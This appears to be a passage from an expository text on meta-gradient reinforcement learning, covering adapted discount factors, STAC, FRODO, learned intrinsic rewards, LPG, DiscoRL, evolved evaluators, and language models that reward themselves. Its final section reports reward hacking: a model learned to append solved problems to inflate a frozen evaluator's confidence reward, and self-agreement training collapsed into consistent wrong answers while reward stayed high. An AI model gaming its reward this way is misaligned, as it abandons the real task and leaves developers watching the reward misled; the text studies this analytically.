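A meta-step size of 0.05 raises γ from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.7. If the algorithm had used 0.7 from the start, the new estimate would have been 1.2 and the squared error 3.24.

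This arithmetic doesn't keep γ below 1. A γ of 2.5, for example, would bring the new estimate to exactly 3 in a single update. Xu and colleagues keep γ between 0 and 1 by adjusting a number x and setting γ = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). They do the same for λ.

For an actor, the meta-objective is the performance of the updated policy, and the accuracy of the critic plays no direct part in it. The algorithm adjusts η so that the update would have given more probability to actions that did well on the new experience. (The meta-step then has a plus sign, because performance should rise. The minus sign in the paper's general rule suits an error.)

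Suppose the actor in the same example chose action a, which had a probability of 0.5. The actor uses a softmax rule with one adjustable preference and a learning rate of 0.5. The advantage is 2, so the preference for a rises by 0.5 and its probability rises to 0.62. The agent takes a again in the next stretch, where the reference return is 3 and the critic's updated estimate is 1, so a has done better than expected. A higher γ would have raised the probability of a more, so the meta-step raises γ from 0.5 to about 0.52. If a had done worse than expected, the meta-step would have lowered γ.

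### Why the critic needs to know the discount factor

When γ changes, the critic's estimates become wrong. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 100 with γ = 0.99 and 200 with γ = 0.995. A critic that was exact before the change would have to relearn its estimates, just as an ordinary critic does after the policy changes. Until then, the actor would learn from outdated values. The policy may also be outdated, because it adapted to the old return.

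Xu and colleagues deal with this by giving the meta-parameters, η, to the critic and the actor as input. A learned matrix turns η into a short list of numbers, which the network receives along with its description of the state. The network can then learn how values depend on γ, so its estimates can change as soon as γ does. This resembles the critics that take the policy as input, except that the extra information concerns how value is defined.

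In the Atari experiments, the median score was 267.9% when the networks received the discount factor γ as an extra input and 183% when they did not. The same agent with a fixed γ scored 211.9%, so adapting γ without giving it to the networks was worse than not adapting it.

### Rewards that are signal and rewards that are noise

A small prediction problem shows what an adapted target can achieve. Ten states follow one another in a fixed order, and there are no actions. Leaving an odd-numbered state always gives a reward of 0.1, while leaving an even-numbered state gives a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic must predict the sum of future rewards, and the algorithm learns a separate discount factor for each state.

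From the first state, the expected total is 0.5, since there are five payments of 0.1. The standard deviation of the total is about 2.2, so a single return is a poor estimate of the expected value. A discount factor of 0 at a noisy state ends the return when the agent arrives there, so the targets for earlier states exclude the random payment. Xu and colleagues found that the meta-gradient learned low discount factors for the noisy states and high ones for the others.

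Such a target is wrong on average. If the discount factors at the noisy states were exactly 0, the target for the first state would be 0.1 instead of 0.5. But it would contain no noise, and with limited experience, a steady target of 0.1 can lead to better predictions than a noisy one that is right on average.

In another problem, the algorithm learned a value of λ for each state. The agent repeatedly moves from a well-known state to one of several states that the critic cannot tell apart, then returns to a well-known one. Entering one of the indistinguishable states might give a reward of 3, for example, and leaving it would then give −3. The critic can't predict the −3 because it can't tell which state the agent is in, so a target that bootstraps there includes the 3 but not the −3. The algorithm learned a high λ for these states, so that the target included the reward observed on leaving,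 and a low λ for the well-known states, where the critic's estimates were reliable.

### Results on 57 Atari games

The main test used IMPALA, an actor-critic system from DeepMind in which many copies of the policy gather experience in parallel. Xu and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games for 200 million frames. Episodes began either from a position taken from human play or after a random sequence of do-nothing actions ("no-op starts"). The table gives median scores, where 0% corresponds to random play and 100% to a human player. Each heading gives the fixed discount factor γ, or the reference value γ′ if the algorithm adapted γ.

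| Adapted during training | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | No-op starts, 0.99 | No-op starts, 0.995 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Adapting γ raised the median in every column. Adapting λ alone helped a little from human starts and hurt from no-op starts. Adapting both was better than adapting γ alone only with the reference value of 0.995. These agents used one γ and one λ for all states because, unlike in the signal-and-noise problem, separate values for different states had brought no significant benefit in preliminary tests.

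Part of the improvement came from tuning the discount factor by hand. Before using meta-gradients, Xu and colleagues trained IMPALA with fixed discount factors of 0.99, 0.995, 0.998 and 0.999, and 0.995 did best. From human starts, that choice alone raised the median score from 144.4% to 211.9%. Meta-gradients then raised it to 292.9%.

### Adapting the rest of the loss function

Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, adapted every differentiable setting in IMPALA's loss function. Their algorithm, STAC, adjusts γ, λ and the weights on the three parts of the loss that train the critic, train the actor and keep the policy random.

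It also adjusts how IMPALA corrects for outdated experience. The copies of the policy that gather experience lag slightly behind the one in training, so IMPALA weights each step by the ratio between the action's probability under the current policy and its probability under the older one. It caps this ratio to limit noise. A hard cap is difficult to adjust by gradient, so STAC uses a mixture:

weight = m × min(cap, ratio) + (1 − m) × ratio

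The meta-gradient adjusts m, which changes the weight. For example, with a ratio of 3 and a cap of 1, the weight is 1 if m = 1 and 2 if m = 0.5.

The meta-objective is IMPALA's ordinary loss with fixed settings, plus a penalty on changes to the policy. A larger version of the algorithm, STACX, adds two more actor-critic pairs on top of the shared network. These extra pairs never choose the agent's actions and serve only to improve the shared features. Each pair has its own meta-parameters, and Zahavy and colleagues report a total of up to 21, compared with two in the 2018 work.

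After 200 million frames, the median score on the 57 Atari games was 243% for IMPALA and 364% for STACX. This rise includes the effect of the extra pairs, although the paper's abstract attributes it to STAC. Atari scores rose consistently as the algorithm adapted more settings. On simulated control tasks where the agent received numerical features instead of images, self-tuning raised the mean score from 217 to 389 out of 1,000.

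Zahavy and colleagues also tested the extra input that had mattered so much in 2018. Without it, adapting γ alone lowered the median slightly, from 243% to 240%. With it, adapting γ and λ gave 280.6%. But STACX did better without the input (364%) than with it (about 307%), so whether the input helps depends on the rest of the system.

The discount factor of the pair that chose the actions settled at 0.995, the same as the fixed value in the meta-objective. The discount factors of the extra pairs changed during training and often fell lower. Across games, the mixing weight m stayed close to 1 early in training and fell later. Zahavy and colleagues caution that these changes show that the settings adapt, but not that any particular change helps.

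In the peer reviews that NeurIPS published for *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (STAC, 2020), one reviewer objected that three training runs per game were too few to draw conclusions about differences in the results. Another pointed out that the algorithm only rescales settings that other people had already tuned well. This is true of the loss weights. STAC multiplies each fixed weight by a number between 0 and 1, so it can reduce the weight but never raise it.

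### A network that computes the target

STAC keeps the general form of the return and changes numbers within it. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) introduced FRODO, a method that replaces the formula with a neural network. The network receives a stretch of experience, including the rewards, the critic's estimates for later states and the probabilities of the actions taken, and outputs the target g directly. The critic moves toward g and the actor uses g − V(s), as before. After every five updates, the algorithm measures the agent's performance with an ordinary actor-critic loss and adjusts the network's parameters.

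One of two small tests of what the network could discover used a game called Catch, in which the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling pellet and earns 1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. The target network saw only three steps of experience at a time, too few to play perfectly without predicting what comes later. FRODO still learned to catch every pellet, so it must have found some form of bootstrapping. The meta-objective used the full return to the end of the episode, which the target network never saw.

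The other test was a prediction problem in which an agent moves at random along five states. The reward for leaving on the right is always 1, while the reward for leaving on the left switches between 0 and −1 every 960 steps, so the correct value of the middle state switches between 0.5 and 0. FRODO's predictions had a lower average error than those of standard TD learning at any of the six values of λ that Xu and colleagues tried, and recovered better after each switch.

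Learning a whole target takes much longer than adjusting two numbers. On the 57 Atari games, FRODO trained for 16 billion frames per game, 80 times as many as the 2018 agents. It improved slowly at first, but its median score later overtook that of an IMPALA agent with the same network. In the eight games that Xu and colleagues examined more closely, the learned target varied over time and generally differed a good deal from IMPALA's, except in Pong, where it stayed close throughout.

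To guide the network, an additional term in the meta-objective encouraged successive targets to be consistent with each other, as the consistency condition from the first section requires of values. A moderate weight on this term made learning much faster. Removing the term made learning slower and less stable, and a large weight also reduced performance. Letting the network output the entire loss instead of a target worked poorly. Xu and colleagues suspect that a learned loss can push an estimate away without limit, whereas updates toward a target can stop once the estimate reaches it.

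### Looking only one update ahead

A meta-gradient with μ = 0 adjusts the target to give the best result after a single update, which may not be best in the long run. Suppose the critic values a state at 0 and overrates the next state at 4, when the reward is 1 and the rewards that follow add up to 2. Without discounting, the target is 5 if λ = 0 and 3 if λ = 1, and the reference return is 3. With a learning rate of 0.5 again, one update moves the estimate to 2.5 if λ = 0 and 1.5 if λ = 1. The meta-gradient therefore lowers λ, because 2.5 is closer to 3, even though repeated updates toward 5 would overshoot the reference return.

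| Updates toward the same target | Estimate with λ = 0 | Error | Estimate with λ = 1 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.375 | 1.375 | 2.625 | 0.375 |

After one update, the inflated target gives the better estimate, because the estimate has moved only halfway to its target. A one-step meta-gradient would therefore lower λ and make the learner rely more on the critic's error. From the third update on, the correct target gives the better estimate.

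One remedy is to look further ahead. Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) tried this in *One Step at a Time* with an actor-critic agent playing Snake, a game in which the snake grows with each fruit it eats and has to avoid running into itself. At each training step, the algorithm made several provisional updates, computed the meta-gradient through all of them, and kept only the first update. They also tried a mixture that averages the meta-gradients for different numbers of updates, with more weight on those for fewer updates. The table gives the average final return of three runs and the standard deviation of the meta-gradient relative to the one-step version.

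| Updates ahead | Final return | Relative noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (fixed settings) | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| Mixture of 1 to 3 | 115 | 1.7 |
| Mixture of 1 to 5 | 113 | 2.6 |

Looking three updates ahead worked better than looking one ahead, but looking ten ahead had no advantage. To test whether noise was responsible, Bonnet and colleagues averaged 256 meta-gradients before every meta-step on the signal-and-noise problem. With this averaging, longer look-ahead led to faster learning. The longer meta-gradients therefore point in a better direction on average, but the noise in a single one hides this. The mixtures kept most of the benefit with much less noise, though their exact ranking in Snake is uncertain because each setting had only three runs.

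### Effects the derivative leaves out

Looking further ahead does not remove every bias. The meta-parameters change the policy, which changes the experience the agent collects, but most meta-gradient algorithms ignore this effect. For example, if a higher γ leads the agent to try the risky option more often, later updates will use more of that option's outcomes.

Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, examined the missing term. If an agent has made k updates and then earns a return R in a test episode, the full meta-gradient of that return is

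E[ ( Σⱼ (dθⱼ/dη)∇ln p(Dⱼ) + (dθₖ/dη)∇ln p(τ) ) R ]

Here Dⱼ is the batch of experience behind update j, τ is the test episode, and p is the probability of that experience under the policy that collected it. Algorithms usually compute only the last term. The sum before it, the sampling correction, accounts for the influence of η on the earlier batches. The 2018 method of Xu and colleagues omits this correction.

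To see how much the omission matters, Vuorio and colleagues used meta-gradients to learn two learning rates, one for early training and one for late training. The agents had to find which of several options gave the highest reward. The learning rates moved away from their best values without the correction, but converged to the same values as an unbiased numerical method when it was included.

The correction is very noisy, however. It contains a term for every episode in every earlier batch, so collecting larger batches for the agent's own updates makes the correction noisier. When the method followed training from start to finish, the variance of the unbiased meta-gradient was several orders of magnitude higher than that of the uncorrected one-step version. (The uncorrected one was also much smaller in size, which explains part of the gap.)

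An ordinary critic cannot safely reduce this noise, because it learned from the same earlier batches that appear in the sampling correction. Its estimates therefore depend on those batches, and using them as a baseline adds bias.

Vuorio and colleagues also found a mistake in several methods meant to make meta-gradients more accurate. These methods estimate the second derivative of the policy's expected return, but the agent computes its update from a finite batch, so the correct derivative is that of the update it made. Estimating the expected return's second derivative instead adds bias, except in special cases.

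In a larger test, an agent searched a grid for one of two objects whose rewards swapped every 6,400 steps, and a small network learned how random the policy should be. The correction seemed to help when the meta-gradient covered only a few updates, but it made learning very slow when the meta-gradient covered many. Evolution strategies, which try random changes instead of differentiating, learned quickly but then lost their gains. Vuorio and colleagues conclude that every estimator they tested has "severe drawbacks", though they tested only a few simple problems.

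One-step methods add a moderate amount of computing time. The 2018 agent processed about 13,000 steps per second, compared with 20,000 for IMPALA on the same hardware. Zahavy and colleagues found that STAC took 71 minutes and IMPALA 70 on one type of hardware, while STAC took 129 and IMPALA 105 on another. Longer look-ahead is more demanding, because the algorithm has to collect experience for each provisional update and keep the whole chain of calculations in memory.

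### The return that stays fixed

Each of these methods needs a measure of success that the meta-gradient does not change, and the direction of the adjustment depends on that measure. Suppose the critic in the worked step has settled at an estimate of 2, which is correct for γ = 0.5. For the same experience, setting γ′ = 1 gives a reference return of 3 and the meta-step raises γ to 0.6, while setting γ′ = 0 gives a reference return of 1 and the meta-step lowers γ to 0.4.

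Performance can be sensitive to this choice. When the 2018 agent adapted both γ and λ, changing γ′ from 0.99 to 0.995 raised its median score under human starts from 221.6% to 292.9%. When it adapted only γ, the same change made little difference under no-op starts. Zahavy and colleagues varied the fixed discount factor on five games and found that STACX beat IMPALA in 72% of the settings. In James Bond and Chopper Command, both agents did worse with a lower discount factor, but STACX's performance fell less. Adapting the target can therefore reduce the effect of a poor reference value but not eliminate it.

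The reference return may also differ from what engineers care about. They judge an Atari agent by its total undiscounted score, but Xu and colleagues use γ′ = 0.995 in the reference return because agents learned better with it than with values closer to 1. Because the reference return usually relies on the critic's estimates after a limited number of steps, an error in the critic can affect both the update and the test of that update.

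### Does the agent ask itself which return works best?

Xu and colleagues summarise their method as the agent asking itself, "which return results in the best performance?" This is accurate in that the adjustment happens within one agent's training and depends on that agent's own results. It also fits the order of events, since the algorithm learns with one target and then checks the outcome on new experience.

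The algorithm calculates whether a slightly higher or lower γ would have made the last update a little better, then adjusts γ by a small step. It never compares two returns. Finding out which return produces the best agent would require training with several returns and comparing the results, as the engineers did when they tried four discount factors to find a good γ′.

A NeurIPS reviewer similarly objected to the STACX paper's description of the agent as reasoning about multiple horizons. The reviewer called this an "unwarranted anthropomorphism", because the agent only minimises several losses with different discount factors. The same criticism applies to the 2018 phrase if a reader takes it to mean that the agent considers its options.

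Ruth could ask such a question in the full sense. Suppose she judges each evening by how she feels at bedtime, and notices that this has led her to smoke more and feel worse by the end of the month. She might compare several other ways of judging an evening and decide to count the next morning as well. From the meta-gradient, she would learn only that giving the next morning slightly more weight would have improved the latest result. She could also ask whether feeling well at the end of the month is the right test. The 2018 algorithm cannot change γ′, and FRODO, which can learn targets that no engineer specified, still adjusts them using a standard return.

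## Does a learned target free the evaluation from a fixed reward?

Every meta-gradient method in the previous section adjusts the learning target to raise a return that engineers define. A system can learn more of its evaluation, such as the reward, what the critic's predictions mean, or the whole rule that turns experience into updates. Researchers have tried all three, and some have removed the outside reward altogether.

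### A reward the system makes for itself

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, trained agents on the sum of two rewards:

r + w·u(s,a)

Here r is the ordinary external reward, such as a change in the game score. The second reward, u, comes from a neural network inside the agent and lies between −1 and 1. Engineers choose the weight w.

The reason for adding u is that a learner with limited experience and memory may do better with a different reward from the one its designer cares about. If the outside reward comes only at the end of a long task, a learned reward can reinforce useful steps along the way. Ruth, who wants to live longer, could do something similar by putting a coin in a jar after every evening without a cigarette, so that she gets a reward the same night.

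In each round of training, the actor first updates its policy to raise the sum of both rewards. The algorithm then estimates how well the new policy does on the outside reward alone, and uses a meta-gradient to change u in the direction that would have made the actor's update better by that measure. A critic that predicts the return from both rewards helps train the actor, and a second critic that predicts only the outside return helps train u.

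In the safe/risky choice, suppose w is 1 and u starts by giving 1 for safe and −1 for risky. The total reward is then 2 for safe and 1 on average for risky, so the actor moves toward safe, even though risky has the higher average outside reward. The algorithm therefore lowers u for safe and raises it for risky, and once u favours safe by less than 1, the actor turns toward risky. The algorithm keeps adjusting u after that, because raising it further for risky would make the next update better still. It is therefore adjusting u to make the actor's updates more useful, not to estimate the outside reward.

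If the outside payments were negated, the same algorithm would push u the other way.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs per game. Agents with a learned reward did better than ordinary A2C agents on all 15, and by more than 10% on nine. They also beat agents that got a small constant bonus for every step they survived, except on Space Invaders and Asterix. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of two extra settings for each game and reported the best, while the A2C agents used default settings.

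A second set of tests avoided this problem by using the same settings for all five simulated robots. The robots received their outside reward only once every 20 steps, as a lump sum. The learned reward improved PPO's results on four of the robots but worsened them on the fifth, Ant.

In one experiment, the actor learned only from u, though the outside reward still trained u. These agents did about as well as those that learned from both rewards on three of the five robots, worse on Hopper, and better on HalfCheetah. A constant bonus could not have produced these results, because it gives a robot no reason to move forward.

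An actor can therefore learn a complex skill entirely from a reward the system made. But u rewards moving forward only because it was learned from the outside reward. Zheng and colleagues keep that outside reward fixed and call it the measure of performance they ultimately care about.

### Learning what the critic should predict

Both critics in that system still predict a return because their designers chose that target. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) leaves this choice to training as well. Its method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), learns a complete update rule, including what an agent should predict and how it should use the predictions.

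An LPG agent has a policy and a list of 30 numbers, y(s), which takes the place of the critic's estimate. Nobody specifies what the numbers mean. A separate network reads a stretch of the agent's experience from the last step to the first. At each step it sees the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode has ended, the probability of the action the agent took, and y for the present state and the next. It outputs two targets, p and ŷ, and the agent's parameters then move along

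p ∇ln π(a|s) − c ∇D(y(s), ŷ)

where D measures how far y(s) is from ŷ and c is a constant. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, p would be the advantage and ŷ would be the critic's learning target. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) accordingly describes LPG as a generalisation of the actor-critic design.

This is hard to learn because y has no effect on behaviour until the rule both gives it useful content and uses that content to set p. The rule learns from many agents at once, each in its own environment. After every few updates, a meta-gradient changes the rule to raise the agents' returns.

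Most of the 15 small training environments were grids in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. In others, the first action determined a reward that came only at the end of the episode. The rule processed only 20 steps at a time, and most episodes were longer, so its predictions had to carry information about later rewards.

Oh and colleagues then examined what y represented. In a grid with a fixed policy, some of y's 30 numbers were high near good objects and spread to neighbouring positions, much as true values do. A small network could recover the true values from y almost as accurately as from an ordinary critic's estimates. It could also recover values for lower discount factors, which an ordinary critic's single number does not contain. From two different random starting settings, the rule moved y to nearly the same result, although the method does not guarantee this.

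So the search rediscovered something close to a critic, but richer than the standard kind. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from a search over formulas for the training objective. Starting from scratch on simple tasks, that search rediscovered temporal-difference learning. When it started from an existing algorithm, two of the formulas it found behaved like known remedies for overestimation.

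As expected, the learned predictions resemble values. The meta-gradient reinforces whatever raises return, and a forecast of return helps the agent do that.

Letting LPG learn what to predict helped. LPG beat A2C on most of the training tasks, while a version that had to use an ordinary value function did much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than A2C. LPG also worked on Atari games, which are more complex than any task it was trained on, and agents trained with it outperformed people on 14 of them. It did worse than A2C on Atari overall, although it did better on Tutankham. It learned slowly on Breakout, and on Yars' Revenge it stopped improving early with a poor policy.

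In LPG, the return is fixed and determines how the rule changes while researchers search for it. Once the search is over, the rule is fixed too. An agent that learns to play Breakout with LPG can't change what its 30 numbers mean or how they affect its policy, just as it couldn't change a rule written by an engineer.

### DiscoRL

Google DeepMind later applied the approach on a much larger scale. DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) presented in *Nature*, uses a "meta-network" to set the training objective for an agent's policy and predictions. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so its update rule is random at first. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns using this rule, and the meta-gradient is computed from their performance.

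DiscoRL agents make some predictions that have no preset meaning, as LPG agents do. Unlike LPG agents, they also learn an ordinary action value. The LPG results had suggested that agents do better with discovered predictions than with a standard critic, but in the *Nature* paper's ablations, removing either the value function or the discovered predictions made DiscoRL's rule weaker.

The first version, Disco57, came from a search on the 57 Atari games and scored 13.86 on them, higher than the existing methods in the comparison. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on the same human-relative scale as the earlier Atari scores but with 1 in place of 100%, so a typical agent improved on random play by almost 14 times as much as a person does. The agents were new, but the search had used the same games, so the score alone doesn't show that the rule works elsewhere. The rule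 also did well on Procgen and a set of three-dimensional tasks called DMLab-30, which is better evidence because the search had used neither. A second version, whose search included those tasks, also performed well in Crafter and other new environments.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues found that the predictions their agents learned to make carried information about upcoming large rewards and about the future entropy of the policy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. A policy that picks each of two actions half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that picks the same action 99% of the time has about 0.08 bits. The predictions bear directly on self-evaluation because they contain some information about how undecided the agent will soon be.

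An ordinary critic has no separate estimate of this kind, because the agent's tendencies affect V only through the rewards they lead to. A forecast of the policy's entropy describes those tendencies directly, so DiscoRL may do better than a standard critic on test 1. But the forecast measures how indecisive the policy will be, not whether that indecision is good or bad. The meta-network determines whether the forecast makes an action more or less likely, and it learned to use the forecast in ways that raised return.

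The meta-objective is still reward. DiscoRL also uses an additional, conventional value function, whose meaning engineers chose, to estimate the meta-gradient, so a hand-designed critic helps guide the search for a better kind of critic.

### Evaluators that only survival selects

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman described simulated creatures that learn without any reward from outside. A creature's only clear sign of failure was its own death, which came too late to teach it anything, so Ackley and Littman let evolution supply the goals as well as the behaviour.

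Each creature has two small neural networks. The action network chooses its movements, and its inherited weights change as the creature learns. The evaluation network takes the creature's sensory input and outputs a single number for how good the present situation is. Its weights are also inherited, but they stay fixed throughout the creature's life. Learning adjusts the action network to make a move more likely if it raised the evaluation and less likely if it lowered it.

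The learning signal is thus

E(s′) − E(s)

where E is the output of the evaluation network. This is the TD error with no discounting and with the reward missing. The two methods differ in what happens to the evaluator afterwards. A critic uses the TD error to correct itself, but if E did so in a world without rewards, its estimates for different situations would drift toward a common value and the signal would disappear. The evaluator can guide learning only because learning doesn't touch it.

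Suppose a creature inherits an evaluation of 0.9 for being near a carnivore and 0.5 for open ground. Each step toward a carnivore raises the evaluation, so the creature becomes good at approaching carnivores. It cannot discover during its life that the evaluation is wrong. A carnivore eats it before it has offspring, which removes its bad evaluator from the population.

Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, but they gave no statistical tests and left out many settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the experiment and chose the missing settings themselves. Their world is a 100-by-100 grid with plants, carnivores, walls, and trees where creatures can hide. They ran 4,000 populations of each kind and stopped every run after 2,000 steps.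 In the table, survival is the number of steps until the last creature died, and populations still alive at the end count as 2,000.

| Creatures | Average survival (steps) | Populations alive at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 8.7% |
| Neither (fixed networks) | 905.4 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 863.8 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 2.3% |

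Adding learning to evolution lengthened survival by about 239 steps, while adding evolution to learning lengthened it by only 61. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random. The short runs may partly explain evolution's weak results. A creature with full energy can move for about 333 steps before it starves, so a run of 2,000 steps leaves little time for selection. The effects described in the original study appeared over more than three million steps.

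The results are weaker evidence for inherited goals than they first appear. Creatures in the learning-only group inherited nothing, so their evaluation networks were presumably random. They still outlived creatures with fixed networks by 109 steps, which well-chosen goals cannot explain. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo do not explain this gain. The advantage of inheriting an evaluator must fall within the remaining 61 steps, some of which may come from inheriting a better action network. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of learned rules, evolution added more to learning, about 128 steps.

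The three-million-step runs also showed how an evaluator can escape selection. If creatures inherit good behaviour, they may survive even with a badly wrong evaluation network, because they reach the right situations before learning has done much harm. Ackley and Littman called this shielding. Selection corrects an evaluator only when its errors affect how long a creature lives or how many offspring it has. Evolution can also build a learned behaviour into the inherited action network over many generations, which is known as the Baldwin effect. The evaluation that first taught the behaviour then matters less and may decay.

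### When learning works against selection

Batali and Grundy (1996) argued in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that learning can help an animal only if it has some innate way of evaluating how its actions affect its chances of reproducing. Their example is pain, since most of what hurts is also harmful. They added that this evaluation has to evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates.

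A later simulation shows what can happen if the two don't match. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) let simulated creatures decide for themselves when to mate, and used energy as the reward for learning. The creatures lost interest in mating. This was probably correct by the standard they learned from, which counted only energy. But a population that stops mating dies out, so learning was working against evolution. The researchers solved the problem by adding a reward that made mating itself always pleasant.

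In that simulation, people noticed the fault and repaired the reward. Other researchers have left more of this work to the simulation. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) combines reinforcement learning with a simplified evolutionary process, so that the agents' rewards change over time. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior* (2025) lets neural-network policies evolve in large simulated ecologies without rewards or objectives. Selection can shape behaviour in such a world without any part of an agent judging what the agent does, so removing the reward may also remove the self-evaluation.

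The fixed part of Ackley and Littman's world is its rules, though they are harder to identify than a reward function. Engineers decide how much energy a plant provides, how much damage a carnivore does and what a creature needs in order to reproduce. In the rebuilt version, reproduction requires 60 units of energy and uses up 50. If the engineers changed the rules so that touching a carnivore provided energy and did no damage, a creature that valued carnivores would leave more offspring than its neighbours, and its evaluation would spread. The population's evaluations would change with the rules, much as a critic's evaluations change with the reward.

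Survival constrains an evaluator more loosely than a reward does. A reward can correct a critic at every update, whereas survival tests a creature's evaluator only once per lifetime, and many different evaluators can pass. Some may assign value to things that have no connection with survival, as long as this does little harm to the creature's chances of surviving. Evolved creatures can therefore have standards that no engineer chose or would have predicted, which is more freedom than any of the meta-gradient methods allow. However, the evaluator is free to change only across generations, because an individual creature keeps the one it was born with.

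### Language models that mark their own answers

In 2025, several groups trained language models on mathematics without the usual program that checks answers, and had each model produce its own reward instead. This goes further than a learned intrinsic reward, because no outside reward is used to adjust the model's own.

One approach is a majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, and the algorithm treats the most common answer as correct. Each response gets a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise.

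Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving 12 four times, 15 three times and three other answers once each. If the most common answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average reward is 0.4. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the responses with 12 have an advantage of +0.6 and the others have −0.4. Training makes 12 more likely, whether or not it is correct.

This can still raise a model's score a good deal. Say a test has 100 questions. On 60 of them, the model's most common answer is correct, and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the correct one a fifth of the time. Its average score is 38%. If training makes it give its most common answer every time, the score rises to 60%, but the model now gives the same wrong answer every time on the 40 questions it used to get right occasionally.

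*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the questions of the 2024 AIME, using the majority vote among the model's own answers in place of the correct ones. The model's average score on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with the model's judgement. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding answers that matched the majority vote raised it by 27.1. Rewarding answers at random still raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Other model families often gained nothing from such rewards. The Qwen model had apparently already learned useful ways of reasoning, and almost any training of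 this type made it use them more. A gain from self-generated reward on this model is therefore poor evidence that it evaluated its answers well.

Another approach rewards a model's confidence. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's next-token probabilities were from uniform and used the average over a response as the reward. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way raised its score on the same 500 problems from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO using correct answers.

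In another experiment, a frozen copy of the original model measured the confidence. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to raise its reward by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its response. The frozen copy assigned very high confidence to the extra text. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the evaluator was the current model, which changed along with the actor.

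That result seems to favour evaluators that learn, but a changing evaluator can fail in another way. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answers. At first it improved about as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, but with longer training its performance collapsed because it had learned to give consistent but wrong answers.

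In the extreme form of this failure, a model answers "0" to every question. It always agrees with itself, so it earns the highest possible reward. It also can't recover, because every response in a group earns 1, which leaves GRPO without a learning signal. Unlike online exploitation of a critic, this failure does not limit itself, because answering "0" really does earn the highest reward.

The researchers could see these collapses only because they had the correct answers and kept them out of training. A developer who watched the self-generated reward alone would have seen it stay high.

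### Where the fixed standard goes

Most of these systems still have a fixed standard, but it applies one level higher. Zheng and colleagues make the actor's reward learnable and train it with a fixed outside reward. In LPG and DiscoRL, the update rule is learned, but the return used to select it stays fixed. Engineers could make that return learnable too, but they would then need something else to determine how it should change. Watson's regress objection to Frankfurt is similar, since a higher-order desire settles a conflict only if something gives it authority. In machine learning, an engineer ends the regress by specifying an objective and keeping it fixed.

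A defender of learned evaluation might reply that this matters little if the top level is as far away as evolution is from Ruth's values. That reply is somewhat convincing for Ackley and Littman's creatures, whose evaluators can come to value things that survival does not require. It is much less convincing for the meta-gradient methods, which correct the evaluator after every update or every few updates. If an intrinsic reward stopped helping to raise the game score, it would soon change back. An evaluator's independence depends on how often the level above corrects it and on how many different evaluators would meet that level's objective.

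However, being further from the fixed criterion at the top does not let an agent revise its own values. Neither the creature that approaches carnivores nor an agent trained with LPG can reweigh its values as Ruth can.

Language models that mark their own answers also have a fixed standard, even though they seem to have no outside reward. Engineers chose the rule that agreement among the model's attempts earns 1, or that confidence earns more than doubt, and the model cannot change it. But the rule has lost its connection to whether the answers are true. Agreement was a reasonable sign of correctness while the attempts were partly independent. Training on agreement makes them less independent, so agreement becomes a less reliable sign of correctness as the model earns more reward for it.

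Removing the outside check therefore leaves the evaluation tied to a standard as fixed as before, but with no way to detect wrong judgements. A model that rewards its own agreement never gets the lower-than-predicted returns that correct an ordinary critic, because whatever it comes to agree on will count as correct.
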